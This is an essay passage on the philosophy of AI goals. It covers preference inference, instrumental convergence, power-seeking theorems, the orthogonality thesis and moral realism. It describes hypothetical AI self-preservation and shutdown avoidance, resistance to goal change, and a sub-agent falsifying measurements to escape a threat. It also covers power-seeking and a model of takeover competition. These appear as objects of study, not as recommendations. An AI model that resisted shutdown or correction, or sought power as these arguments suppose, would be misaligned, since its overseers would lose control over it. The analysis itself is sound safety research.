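A mathematical version of the second premise is easy to prove. For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to every history in which the agent did what the policy says and 0 to every other history. The policy maximises this function. A rock likewise maximises a utility function that rewards lying still. Some utility function fits any agent's behaviour, so we cannot use the existence of one to judge whether the agent has goals.

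Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined whether an observer could do better by preferring simple explanations. They divide a person into a reward function R, which here means the person's own preferences, and a *planner* p, which turns any preferences into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and weaknesses. An explanation fits the observed policy π if

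p(R) = π

Any preferences at all can fit any policy, given a suitable planner. For example, one planner ignores the preferences and always produces π.

Suppose a woman sets her alarm for six every night, switches it off every morning and sleeps until eight. Each row of this table explains all of this behavior.

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To get up at six | Sensibly at night, badly when sleepy |
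| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed routine |
| To avoid doing what she does | She always takes the worst action |

Watching her for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. They also argue that Occam's razor favours the other three rows over the first.

The measure of simplicity here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Each explanation combines a planner and preferences that together produce the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. A very short program can also turn the policy into any of the last three explanations, so those three are among the simplest possible. For example, if the policy takes 10,000 bits and each conversion adds at most 50, no explanation takes fewer than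 9,950 bits, and the last three take at most 10,050.

Simplicity also can't distinguish a set of preferences from its exact opposite. If we reverse the woman's preferences and make her planner aim for the worst result, the two changes cancel out and add only a few bits to the description.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a reasonable explanation such as the first row is more complex because it has to record in detail how people go wrong. In one experiment, people offered different prices for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include the size of each such bias. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument.

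A contrived programming language could express the reasonable explanation in a single digit, so Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.

They conclude that people must share assumptions about one another that do not come from observation alone. Lewis's principle of charity is one such assumption. It works well between humans because humans are alike, but it could mislead us about a foreign agent. An anthropologist among the pebble sorters might assume that they marry for love, that they trade for comfort, and that their heaps are a religious custom.

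We may still be able to tell that an agent has a goal without knowing what it is. The online article *Instrumental convergence* imagines finding an alien machine of unknown purpose. We could recognise it as the product of a search for something that works, because many different purposes would lead to the same design.

### Familiar conduct from foreign ends

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that agents with very different goals would act alike in some ways. Even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off, because it couldn't win games while off. By a "drive", he meant a tendency that will be present unless the designers counteract it. Nick Bostrom called the general claim *instrumental convergence* in 2012. His list of shared aims includes self-preservation, self-improvement, acquiring resources, keeping one's goals unchanged and developing better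 technology. If he is right, agents with foreign goals would often behave in ways we recognise.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of the claim. Suppose a machine must choose between two doors. One leads to shutdown and the other to three rooms, in any of which it can stay for ever. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four final states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, a machine that maximises its average reward over time avoids shutdown.

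The general theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes, D and D′. Each outcome specifies how much of its time the agent ends up spending in each state. The theorem applies if D contains a copy of D′, meaning that we can turn D′ into part of D by swapping states. The states involved must also play no part in any other long-run outcome that could be uniquely best for some goal. Now take any reward function and rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way. Then

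number of arrangements that favour D ≥ number that favour D′

If D also contains an outcome that could be uniquely best for some goal, then D is strictly better under some reward functions. Shutdown is a single state that an agent can't leave, so the set of all other outcomes usually contains something better. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to avoid dying immediately, even if they are unrelated to the game's score.

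Turner and colleagues define *power* as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. If rewards are drawn at random between 0 and 1, a patient agent that can settle in only one state expects a reward of 1/2, one with a choice of two states expects 2/3, and one with a choice of three expects 3/4. But more power isn't always worth having. In one example, an action leads to a power of 3/4 instead of 2/3 but is best for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the rest.

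The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and that the agent always knows which one it is in and follows a policy that maximizes its long-run average reward. The required symmetry between outcomes may not exist in an irregular world. "Most" refers to a count of possible arrangements of rewards, and designers do not choose an arrangement at random. Turner and colleagues expect similar results to hold more widely but say they have not proved that superintelligent machines will seek power.

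In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes most of Bostrom's list. He points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve its mind first.

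To test the claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent machine with desires chosen at random. Each complete way the world could turn out gets its value independently of the others, and no outcome has a higher expected value than any other. He proves that if the machine faces a single decision, it is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions, even if only one of them acquires resources.

With three or more actions, the choice is biased toward actions whose outcomes are certain. An action that might lead to many different outcomes has an expected utility that averages many random values, so it will probably be close to the middle. An action with only one possible outcome is more likely to have an expected utility at one extreme, and so is more likely to be the best. In Gallow's illustration, the machine's chances of choosing each of three actions are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

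Two more biases appear when the machine makes a series of decisions. The first is towards waiting. Suppose it can take today's prize or wait and choose one of four later ones, and its desires for the five outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution. Today's prize is its favourite only a fifth of the time, so it will wait four times out of five. The second bias is towards keeping its desires. Suppose it can choose between two outcomes if it keeps them, but will certainly choose a third if it changes them. Keeping them is better two-thirds of the time, because each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be its current favourite.

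Gallow and Turner's team agree that agents with random goals tend to keep their options open, but Gallow denies that this is the same as trying to survive. He imagines a machine that can end the game safely or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time it survives. Roulette may lead to many more choices, so the tendency to keep options open favours playing. The two accounts differ partly because Gallow's machine can have preferences about what it did to reach a state, whereas rewards in the team's theorem depend only on which states the agent is in. His machine might prefer not to interrupt its calculation of pi to seize a power station.

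Gallow's result for single decisions weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. Resources are useful mainly because of what an agent can do with them later, and a model with only one decision leaves that out. Gallow's models of repeated decisions do include later choices, but none includes an action that gives the machine more resources for pursuing its goal.

Other recent work also accepts a limited form of the thesis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in it, but notes that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. The thesis is more useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences establishes a version strong enough to show that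 AI would disempower humanity.

Gallow's argument depends heavily on how goals are sampled. Replying to readers of a draft, he said that this was the place to object and that he had used the most natural method he could think of. His method assigns a value to each outcome independently, so we can't infer how much a machine wants a world with a thousand and one paperclips from how much it wants an otherwise identical world with a thousand. Nearly all agents sampled this way resemble the machine with a billion random numbers, and their preferences follow no pattern we could describe.

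The paperclip machine is a rare exception. Its goal always leaves room for more paperclips, so steel, electricity and its own survival are useful to it in most circumstances. Steel has no such general use for an agent with patternless desires, which may like or dislike the outcomes steel leads to. Instrumental convergence is therefore most plausible for agents whose ends are foreign but simple and open-ended. It gives us much less reason to expect familiar behavior from agents whose preferences are unintelligible.

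## The orthogonality thesis and the arguments for it

How an agent with foreign ends would behave matters only if such an agent is possible. The claim that it is possible is usually called the *orthogonality thesis*, a name Bostrom gave it in 2012. In his wording, which has become the usual one, an agent could in principle combine "more or less any level of intelligence" with "more or less any final goal". Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, which are orthogonal (at right angles), with a possible agent at every point.

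Both uses of "more or less" leave room for exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal or the processing power to act on it. An intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

### Possible, easy or likely

People use "orthogonality" for at least three claims: that intelligent agents with foreign goals are possible, that a foreign goal makes an intelligent agent no harder to build, and that the intelligent machines people actually build are likely to have foreign goals. Bostrom's thesis is only about possibility. He adds in a footnote that it might not be easy to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans, even if we knew how to build one.

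Yudkowsky distinguishes two claims in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online article that he and others last updated in 2025. *Weak orthogonality* is the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. *Strong orthogonality* adds that pursuing a goal involves no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it. Some goals are impossible for any agent to achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. But working out how to make paperclips is fairly easy, so if strong orthogonality is true, a machine that wants paperclips need not be inefficient, convoluted or unable to reflect on itself.

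Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) use "strong" differently in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. Their strong thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any goal in any given environment. Their weak thesis is that each combination is possible in some environment.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
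| Weak orthogonality | A goal that no highly intelligent agent could have |
| Strong orthogonality (Yudkowsky) | An achievable goal that handicaps any agent that has it |
| Every-environment version (Miller and colleagues' "strong" thesis) | An environment in which intelligent agents give up their goals |
| Foreign goals are likely | Evidence that the people who build intelligent machines usually give them human goals |

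### Can beliefs change what an agent wants?

Bostrom's philosophical argument is mainly a defence against one objection, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Any sufficiently intelligent agent will acquire certain beliefs, for example about what is good.
2. Anyone who has these beliefs has a motive to act on them.
3. This motive outweighs all others.
4. So no sufficiently intelligent agent will devote itself to paperclips.

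Bostrom can answer the objection if any one of its premises is false. If Hume was right that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire, the second premise is false. Even if Hume was wrong, the third might be false, because an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override the motive a belief gives it. High intelligence might also not require the beliefs in question. Finally, Bostrom suggests that a highly intelligent system could be so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs or desires, and that designers might still be able to direct it towards any goal.

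People's desires sometimes override their beliefs about what they ought to do. A smoker may believe she ought to stop, feel some pull from that belief, and still light another cigarette. A philosopher who thinks full understanding always prevails over desire will say she does not fully understand why she ought to stop. Bostrom can then return to the first premise and reply that a machine might lack whatever faculty full understanding requires, yet still reason perfectly about how to achieve its goals. Moral realists dispute this reply.

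The suggestion about alien minds raises a different problem, which is how something without desires could have a final goal. Stuart Armstrong's informal definition in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) would help. He counts an agent as having a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a machine ends up making ice cream wherever we put it, making ice cream is one of its goals. But a marble that always rolls to the bottom of a bowl would also pass this test, so the definition needs a further condition, perhaps that the agent can find new means when the old ones fail.

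Even if Bostrom's defence succeeds, it removes only one reason to think foreign goals impossible. He also argues for their possibility from the number of possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical compared with everything else a mind could be. Yudkowsky argues that if a million bits are enough to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and the claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true.

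But the same reasoning would make it likely that some brilliant mind believes that 2 + 2 = 5. A reader commenting on Arbital's copy of the article, *Orthogonality Thesis*, compared it to arguing that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers. Yudkowsky accepts that the size of the space of possible minds does not settle the matter, but thinks that pointing it out helps correct people who imagine AI as a single new species with its own typical wants.

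### From an ideal agent to a real one

A more specific argument starts from ideal agents:

1. For any utility function that meets a modest mathematical condition, there is an ideal agent that maximises it.
2. These agents all use the same methods of prediction and planning.
3. An ideal agent could design the best possible real machine for achieving its goal.
4. So highly intelligent real machines could have any of these goals.

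Utility-based versions of AIXI support the first two premises. Armstrong supports the third by imagining an agent like AIXI, with impossibly large resources, whose task is to design and train an AI that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. He argues that it doesn't matter that nobody could build the designer, because if the designer could succeed, the AI it designed is possible.

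He is right about that, but the best machine that could actually be built for a goal might still be a poor one. An engineer with unlimited money and intelligence could find the fastest possible bicycle that weighs one gram, but nobody could ride it. The dispute is about whether the ideal designer could produce a highly intelligent machine with the goal. The designer might even discover that the best machine for making paperclips had a different goal and made paperclips to achieve it.

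Yudkowsky tries to close the gap with evidence from more detailed designs. Researchers have described "tiling agents", which can reason about their own successors and keep their goals stable. He reports that in early 2017 the latest of these needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. If the time were 2^(2^n) steps, a statement of size 10 would take about 10³⁰⁸ steps. These agents are far from practical, but their designers can give them any utility function. Someone who thinks all AIs will come to value sentient life must claim that researchers can make such designs efficient when the goal is valuing sentient life but not when it is making paperclips, and Yudkowsky knows of no reason to expect this.

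This is a good reply to anyone who expects all machines to become benevolent, because they must explain why efficiency would favour benevolence. It is weaker against a general doubt that every goal has an efficient design. We can't infer much from the lack of a known obstacle when nobody has come close to a practical version. Yudkowsky also concedes that some designs suit only some goals. AIXI-tl, a computable variant of AIXI, can pursue only goals about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and would be hard to adapt to the goal of having real diamonds exist. Supporters of the "obliqueness thesis" go further, arguing that limits on computation partly tie goals to intelligence. The ideal agents make weak orthogonality more plausible, but they do not prove it for machines that could exist.

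### What someone who denies the thesis must accept

Armstrong narrows the thesis before defending it. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is not too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He then argues that it would be very strange if this were false:

1. If the narrowed thesis is false, there is some goal G that no effective real-world agent could have.
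2. In that case, no designer could build such an agent, no course of training could produce one, and no evolutionary pressure could lead to one.
3. A rich and determined human society could not achieve G either, since the society would itself be an effective agent with that goal.
4. These consequences are incredible, so the narrowed thesis is true.

To illustrate the second step, Armstrong imagines designers with a million years, huge resources and the strongest possible motive. A powerful being might promise them great rewards if they succeeded and destroy them if they failed. It could also guarantee that nobody would ever run the machine, so they would have no moral reason to refuse.

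But Armstrong acknowledges that these consequences follow from the denial and illustrate how strong it is. They are not separate evidence against it. Someone who already had grounds to think G impossible for an intelligent agent would expect every attempt to fail, just as physicists accept that no society could build a perpetual motion machine, even in a million years.

The claim about what a society could achieve is different, because we have experience of societies. People have organised themselves to build pyramids, fight crusades and land on the moon, and it is hard to doubt that they could devote themselves to making paperclips if their survival depended on it. If a society can count as an agent, as Armstrong assumes, this would be a capable agent with a very strange goal. But its members would be making paperclips in order to survive. The example therefore supports weak orthogonality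 only if anything an agent can pursue as a means is something it could also want for its own sake.

### Paid to make paperclips

Yudkowsky argues for this step by imagining that aliens credibly promise us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make.

1. We could work out how to make a great many paperclips.
2. To do so, we would need to answer only factual questions, such as how many paperclips a plan would produce and how to find a plan that produces more.
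3. A machine that could answer these questions could act on the answers without any payment.
4. So a machine could make paperclips for their own sake at least as well as we could make them for money.

*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) quotes a 2013 remark in which Yudkowsky expresses the third premise more mechanically, saying that we could construct the agent by "hooking up that answer to motor output".

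The example helps separate how strange a goal is from how hard it is to plan for. People working for the aliens would still grow food, since they would make fewer paperclips if they starved. Likewise, a machine would not need curiosity to study electromagnetism. If we can predict that the research would eventually lead to more paperclips, a machine that predicts as well as we do can too.

But someone who takes the aliens' money already knows how to plan. She learned over many years, through play, curiosity, ambition and perhaps fear of embarrassment, and the payment gives her a new use for that ability. The example leaves open whether an agent that cared only about paperclips from the beginning could have learned as much.

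The aliens who pay her also keep her goal fixed from outside. If she is unsure whether a bent staple counts as a paperclip, she can ask them. A machine that wants paperclips for their own sake has to settle such questions itself. The reader who raised the example of prime factorisation also asked what such a machine would count as a paperclip once it learned that static electricity can hold papers together, and objected that Yudkowsky's argument seems to be about how hard a goal is to achieve, not how hard it is to hold.

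Yudkowsky says it would count against the orthogonality thesis if wanting paperclips made it especially difficult for an agent to go on wanting them, or to build successors that wanted them. He expects no such difficulty because an agent judges any change of goal by the goal it already has. Gandhi, for example, would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. By this argument, a paperclip machine would have a motive to keep its goal, but it might still fail to do so. The Gandhi example also doesn't show how intelligent an agent can become while its goal stays the same.

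The thought experiment makes a strong case that planning ability can serve a foreign goal. A foreign goal could still add difficulty, because an agent may need more than planning ability to learn, interpret its goal and keep it.

### Joining a goal to a planner

Weak orthogonality requires only a machine that works, even an inelegant one, and Armstrong suggests building it from parts. Some people would do almost anything at gunpoint, without being any less intelligent than before. He proposes putting the gunman and the victim into the same program. One part measures progress towards the goal and threatens to erase the other part if progress is too slow. The threatened part needs human-level intelligence and a strong wish to survive, while the part that threatens it can be quite simple.

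The obvious weakness of this design is that the threatened part would have a reason to falsify the measurements or disable the threat, and greater intelligence would make it better at both. Ring and Orseau's delusion box creates the same problem. Armstrong expects that a threatened part that resembled a human at all would soon adopt the goal as its own, as some hostages come to side with their captors. That may be true, but the design would then depend on a trait peculiar to humans.

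His best construction uses an *Oracle*, a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone acted in a certain way.

1. Suppose that we can build an Oracle.
2. We can also build a machine of human-level intelligence with goal G.
3. This machine can ask the Oracle about the results of its options and choose the one that best achieves G.
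4. The two machines together form a superintelligent agent with goal G.

Anyone who accepts the second premise but denies the conclusion must therefore hold that Oracles are impossible. Armstrong finds this hard to believe, since every superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its own actions. An opponent would have to say that a superintelligence could make these predictions only while pursuing certain goals and would lose the ability if its goals changed.

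An opponent could reject the first premise by arguing that a sufficiently intelligent machine would care how people used its answers, and might refuse to help or mislead them. This objection assumes that no one can build a superintelligent predictor without giving it goals of its own, and that assumption needs an argument. The human-level machine may also miss the best plans if it asks only about those it invented itself, so it should ask the Oracle to suggest plans as well. If the Oracle is truly obedient, the construction makes a good case for weak orthogonality, at least for goals that the human-level machine can understand.

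Machines joined in this way might waste time or computing power, which matters for strong orthogonality. In comments on Arbital, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed how much waste would be acceptable. Yudkowsky proposed counting orthogonality as true if a paperclip machine could think about 95 per cent as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources, and have technology about as advanced. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, on which the gap would shrink towards zero as agents became more sophisticated. He thought 99 per cent confidence in orthogonality was far too high even if the standard were only 50 per cent efficiency, although he would then call the claim "very likely".

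Christiano used a simple model to estimate how much a small handicap would reduce a project's chance of taking over the world. In the model, two projects compete and the more productive one wins. If luck typically doubles or halves a project's productivity, one with a 5 per cent handicap still wins about 48 per cent of the time. So strong orthogonality could be slightly false without making much practical difference.

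Christiano also thought that if orthogonality failed, it would more likely fail for human values than for paperclips, partly because an agent might have to do slightly more work to pursue a complex goal. Evidence against strong orthogonality would therefore not necessarily be reassuring.

### Goals that do not combine with intelligence

Armstrong writes that "The Orthogonality thesis, taken literally, is false". An agent may want to be much less efficient, or to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. Such an agent might start out intelligent but would not remain so, and it is hard to see how it would have become intelligent. Another of his examples draws on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent system of reasoning that can handle arithmetic leaves some statements unproved. An agent might want to prove a statement that the more intelligent agent it could become would leave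 unproved, and this goal changes with the agent's intelligence.

These examples refute the claim that every goal can accompany every level of intelligence indefinitely, but not Bostrom's weaker claim about "more or less any" goal. Armstrong's narrowed thesis explicitly excludes such cases. Most foreign goals, including making paperclips, do not refer to the agent's intelligence.

Complex goals are a larger exception. Armstrong mentions a goal that would take five planets' worth of material to describe, and an agent that needs twenty years each time it checks its goal. Goals too large to store are easy to construct. Suppose an agent distinguishes outcomes by 300 yes-or-no facts. These have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the agent assigned an unrelated value to each combination, nothing could hold the full list. Christiano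 points out that an agent can also have a goal indirectly, such as wanting whatever is written in a certain envelope, but this goal would be too long to write down anywhere.

Almost all the utility functions on those outcomes are equally patternless. If "more or less any final goal" means most utility functions in the mathematical sense, the thesis is false for every physically possible agent. It is plausible only for goals with a manageable description, but those still include making paperclips, calculating digits of pi and many other things that no human wants for their own sake.

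The third kind of counterexample depends on the agent's surroundings. Miller and colleagues argue that an agent may gain by changing its final goal if other agents can at least partly see what that goal is. They imagine a machine that promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Suppose good treatment would bring the machine ten more paperclips and the reward would use up three. Once Alice has treated it well, the machine gains nothing by rewarding her. She foresees this and treats it badly, so it gets none of the extra paperclips. The machine can do better by the standard of its original goal if it visibly changes its utility function so that it hates breaking promises. Alice can then trust it, and it ends up with seven more paperclips.

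In an example from Häggström, a paperclip machine replaces its goal entirely. A far more powerful machine, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, threatens to destroy the paperclip machine and every paperclip it finds. It promises a permanent heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip machine adopts its goal instead. The paperclip machine calculates that accepting will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that the threat seems not to work if the paperclip machine follows *functional decision theory*, a controversial account of rational choice developed partly to protect agents from blackmail.

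A series of such changes can end badly by the machine's original values. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip machine and a thumbtack machine that form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. A third machine, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because they expect the extra thumbtacks to outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The first machine now wants paperclips not to exist, although it approved of each change at the time. It could have prevented this by making its first change on the condition that it would never accept another that was worse for paperclips.

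The pressure is greatest where many equally advanced machines compete for scarce resources, cannot agree to limit the competition, and die if they fall slightly behind. Each can gain an advantage by caring a little less about its original goal and a little more about whatever makes others treat it well. Miller and colleagues conclude that the survivors might converge on nearly the same utility function. They say a stable mixture, such as one of aggressive and passive machines, is also possible.

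If agents can read and rewrite goals as Miller and colleagues suppose, these cases defeat the claim that orthogonality holds in every environment. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, the published paper, targets this strong version. Weak orthogonality survives, and Miller and colleagues accept that a machine could want only paperclips. They also say the full thesis holds for an agent much more powerful than any other. The competing agents would not converge on human values either, because what they came to want would depend on what helped them survive.

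Yudkowsky's strong form is harder to assess. He also states it as the claim that an agent that wants an outcome for its own sake can be at least as good at achieving it as one that is paid to do so. If powerful neighbours could read goals and attacked anything that loved paperclips, an agent that made paperclips only for money might do better, which would be a counterexample to this version. But the original version could still be true, because the extra difficulty would come from the neighbours and not from the thinking needed to make paperclips.

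### From possible to likely

Critics complain that defenders of orthogonality refute an extreme view and then rely on a much stronger claim than they have defended. The extreme view is what Armstrong calls *convergence*, that all superintelligent machines designed by humans would end up with one of a few goals. Armstrong replies that designers with some other goal would do everything they could to prevent this, and it is hard to believe that they would always fail. He admits that his argument is weaker against *incompleteness*, the view that no such machine could have goals from certain large categories, although incompleteness alone would contradict the thesis.

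The critics argue that both views could be false and most superintelligent machines might still have human-friendly goals, since the people who build them will mostly want to survive and may find such goals easy enough to produce. Part of the confusion comes from the word "orthogonal", which in statistics often means "uncorrelated", so the thesis can sound like the claim that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated. Neither Bostrom's arguments nor Armstrong's list of brilliant scientists with very different morals, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton and the murderer Ted Kaczynski, support that claim. A few chosen examples can show that intelligence does not guarantee goodness, but they cannot show that the two are unrelated.

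Some people argue that a superintelligent machine will almost certainly have an unfriendly goal, since friendly goals are a tiny fraction of all possible goals. This would follow if designers picked goals at random. Armstrong instead expects them to aim at a narrow target, though they may miss it or discover too late that it was the wrong one.

Bostrom goes beyond possibility in one place, where he says it is probably technically easier to build a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. His thesis does not imply this. The separate reason to believe it is that a programmer can define the digits of pi in a few lines of code, while nobody knows how to define human welfare. This is a good reason if programmers have to write the goal by hand, but a weaker one if machines can learn goals from examples. Even if the pi machine is easier to build, people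 may not build it, because hardly anyone wants a superintelligence that cares only about pi.

The best reply to the critics is that the thesis was meant as a warning, not a forecast. Yudkowsky uses it to argue that a friendly AI can be built, and that if the builders get it wrong, the AI will not automatically decide to be friendly. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* similarly takes the thesis to mean that high intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goal, and treats the default tendencies of such agents as a separate question. Anyone who relies on intelligence alone to make a machine safe needs it to work every time, so showing that it can fail is enough to refute them.

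If the orthogonality thesis is only a warning, we can't use it to estimate how probable foreign goals are. To do that, we need evidence about how people build machines, which goals they try to give the machines, and how often they succeed.

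## Whether reason or moral knowledge would change an intelligent agent's goals

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. If they are correct, a very intelligent agent might discover that paperclips are not worth pursuing, much as it might discover a mistake in its physics, and give them up. Bostrom answered a shorter version of this argument, which in full needs four premises:

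1. There are moral truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would find them.
3. Anyone who knows a moral truth has some motive to act on it.
4. In a sufficiently intelligent agent, that motive would prevail.

Together they imply that such an agent would end up acting morally, whatever goals it started with. Häggström calls much the same combination of views the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it is true but accepts that if it is, most of his case for the paperclip machine fails.

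### Finding moral truths

Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) cites a 2020 survey of philosophers who work on metaethics, the study of what morality is. About 65 per cent accepted moral realism or leaned towards it, and about 26 per cent favoured anti-realism. In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), David Enoch defends a strong form of realism, in which moral truths are objective, universal and not reducible to facts of any other kind.

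Realists often appeal to cases like Parfit's man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. His preferences seem mistaken even if they are perfectly consistent, which suggests there is something for them to be mistaken about. Anti-realists such as Street reply that a person's reasons depend on what that person values. A realist can answer that we don't treat reasons for belief this way, since evidence supports a conclusion whether or not anyone cares about evidence. But an agent that ignores evidence will soon fail by its own standards, while Parfit's man may never regret his indifference.

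Parfit's example also poses a problem for the claim that intelligence leads to moral truth. He chose it to show that a preference can be irrational even if it involves no error of fact or logic. If he is right, better reasoning about facts and logic might never correct such a preference.

The usual argument that a superintelligence would recognise moral truths is that a good general reasoner cannot have one large blind spot. A machine capable of taking over the world would know calculus and would know that no bachelor is married. Nobody learns such things by observation alone, so a machine that can work them out might also work out that suffering is bad. In 2020 the philosopher Peter Railton argued that learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation may have a common basis with learning to respond to features relevant to knowledge. He cited the cognitive deficits of psychopaths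 as evidence. If he is right, it would be hard to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its intelligence. Dung points out that this would make an immoral superintelligence unlikely but not impossible.

The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks, because a false mathematical claim contradicts other things we can prove, while a false moral view may be entirely coherent. Reasoning removes conflicts between beliefs, but agents with different starting points could remove all their conflicts and still disagree. An agent that began by valuing paperclips might end up valuing them more consistently. Realists reply that reasoning does more than make existing beliefs consistent. Someone who at first sees nothing wrong with ignoring pain on Tuesdays may reflect and come to see that the day of the week is irrelevant. That does seem to happen to people, but they already care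 about pain on other days, so the example doesn't show that reflection would make an agent care about pain if it didn't already.

Realists also warn against relying on imagination. We can imagine a brilliant person who rejects evolution, but we would still expect an excellent general reasoner to accept it. The same might be true of a brilliant machine that sees no value in anything except paperclips. However, a machine that rejected evolution would sooner or later make bad predictions about how bacteria respond to drugs, which would give it a reason to correct its mistake. False moral beliefs need not lead to any bad predictions. To manage people, a machine has to know what they consider wrong, but it can learn this psychological fact without deciding whether they are right.

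Enoch faces a similar difficulty in explaining human moral knowledge, because he thinks moral truths have no causal effects and so cannot have shaped our beliefs. He suggests that evolution shaped our moral beliefs to promote something like survival, and that they roughly match the truth because this aim happens to be good. He admits that this involves some luck. A machine whose training promoted only paperclips would not acquire roughly true moral beliefs in this way.

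### Knowing and being moved

Dung grants that a superintelligence would be better than anyone else at saying what one ought to do, and might write the best papers in ethics. But the orthogonality thesis is about what an agent wants, and a machine that wants only paperclips has no motive to change its goals to fit the conclusions of its papers.

This reply assumes that moral knowledge does not motivate by itself. *Moral internalism* is the view that it does. In a strong version, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. According to *moral externalism*, she could make the judgement without being motivated, because the motive must come from something else, such as a wish to be a good person. In the same survey, about 41 per cent of the specialists favoured internalism and 45 per cent externalism.

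The realist argument requires both realism and internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent of the specialists would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower. Counting philosophers doesn't show who is right, but a reader who finds realism plausible would still need reasons to accept the rest of the argument.

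Critics of internalism point to the *amoralist*, a person who understands morality well but does not care about it. Imagine a professor who gives her students excellent advice about their duties to their parents but has never felt any inclination to call her own. Psychopaths may be real examples. Strong internalists do not usually deny that such people exist, but they do deny that the professor sincerely judges that she ought to call. Perhaps she uses "ought" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call a duty, or perhaps she has not fully mastered the word.

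Dung's main point is that this defence makes internalism useless as a safeguard, because internalists are then stating a condition for describing someone as making a moral judgement, not predicting how a judgement will affect a mind. If a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist could say only that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

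The realist faces a dilemma over whether making a sincere moral judgement includes being moved by it. If it does, moral knowledge brings a motive, but we lose our reason to expect that intelligence brings moral knowledge, because a machine could have all the professor's learning and still not be moved. If it doesn't, a superintelligence may well make moral judgements, but the realist has to explain why they would motivate it.

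One explanation appeals to experience. A person who has been in severe pain knows something about it that a textbook could not convey, and this knowledge motivates people. Perhaps a machine that felt pleasure would recognise it as more worthwhile than paperclips. This is a substantive claim about how minds work, and it might be true of human minds. But the machine may not be conscious. Some realists reply that it would have to be conscious to become so capable, or that it would try to have the experience after learning how highly people value it. But a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would try this only if it expected to make more paperclips by doing so.

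Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A machine need not be psychologically normal, and if practical rationality includes acting on one's moral judgements, a machine could be superb at planning without being practically rational either. The weaker view would not apply to such a machine.

Bostrom argued that even a real moral motive might be too weak to matter. According to Müller and Cannon, Kant held that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and better motivation to act on it. Modern realists add that people often know what is right but fail to do it because they are weak-willed, and that a fully rational machine would not have this defect. But weakness of will is a failure by one's own standards, as when a dieter eats cake despite wanting, on the whole, not to. A paperclip machine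 with a faint moral motive shows no weakness of will if it goes on making paperclips, because that is what it most wants to do.

Realists also observe that developers train modern systems instead of writing desires into them, and that people have reasoned their way out of some attitudes that evolution gave them. Both observations are correct, but neither shows that reasoning must override a trained desire. When reflection changes what people do, it usually leads one of their existing concerns to outweigh another. Someone who overcomes disgust at a stranger's illness, for example, already has some sympathy for the stranger.

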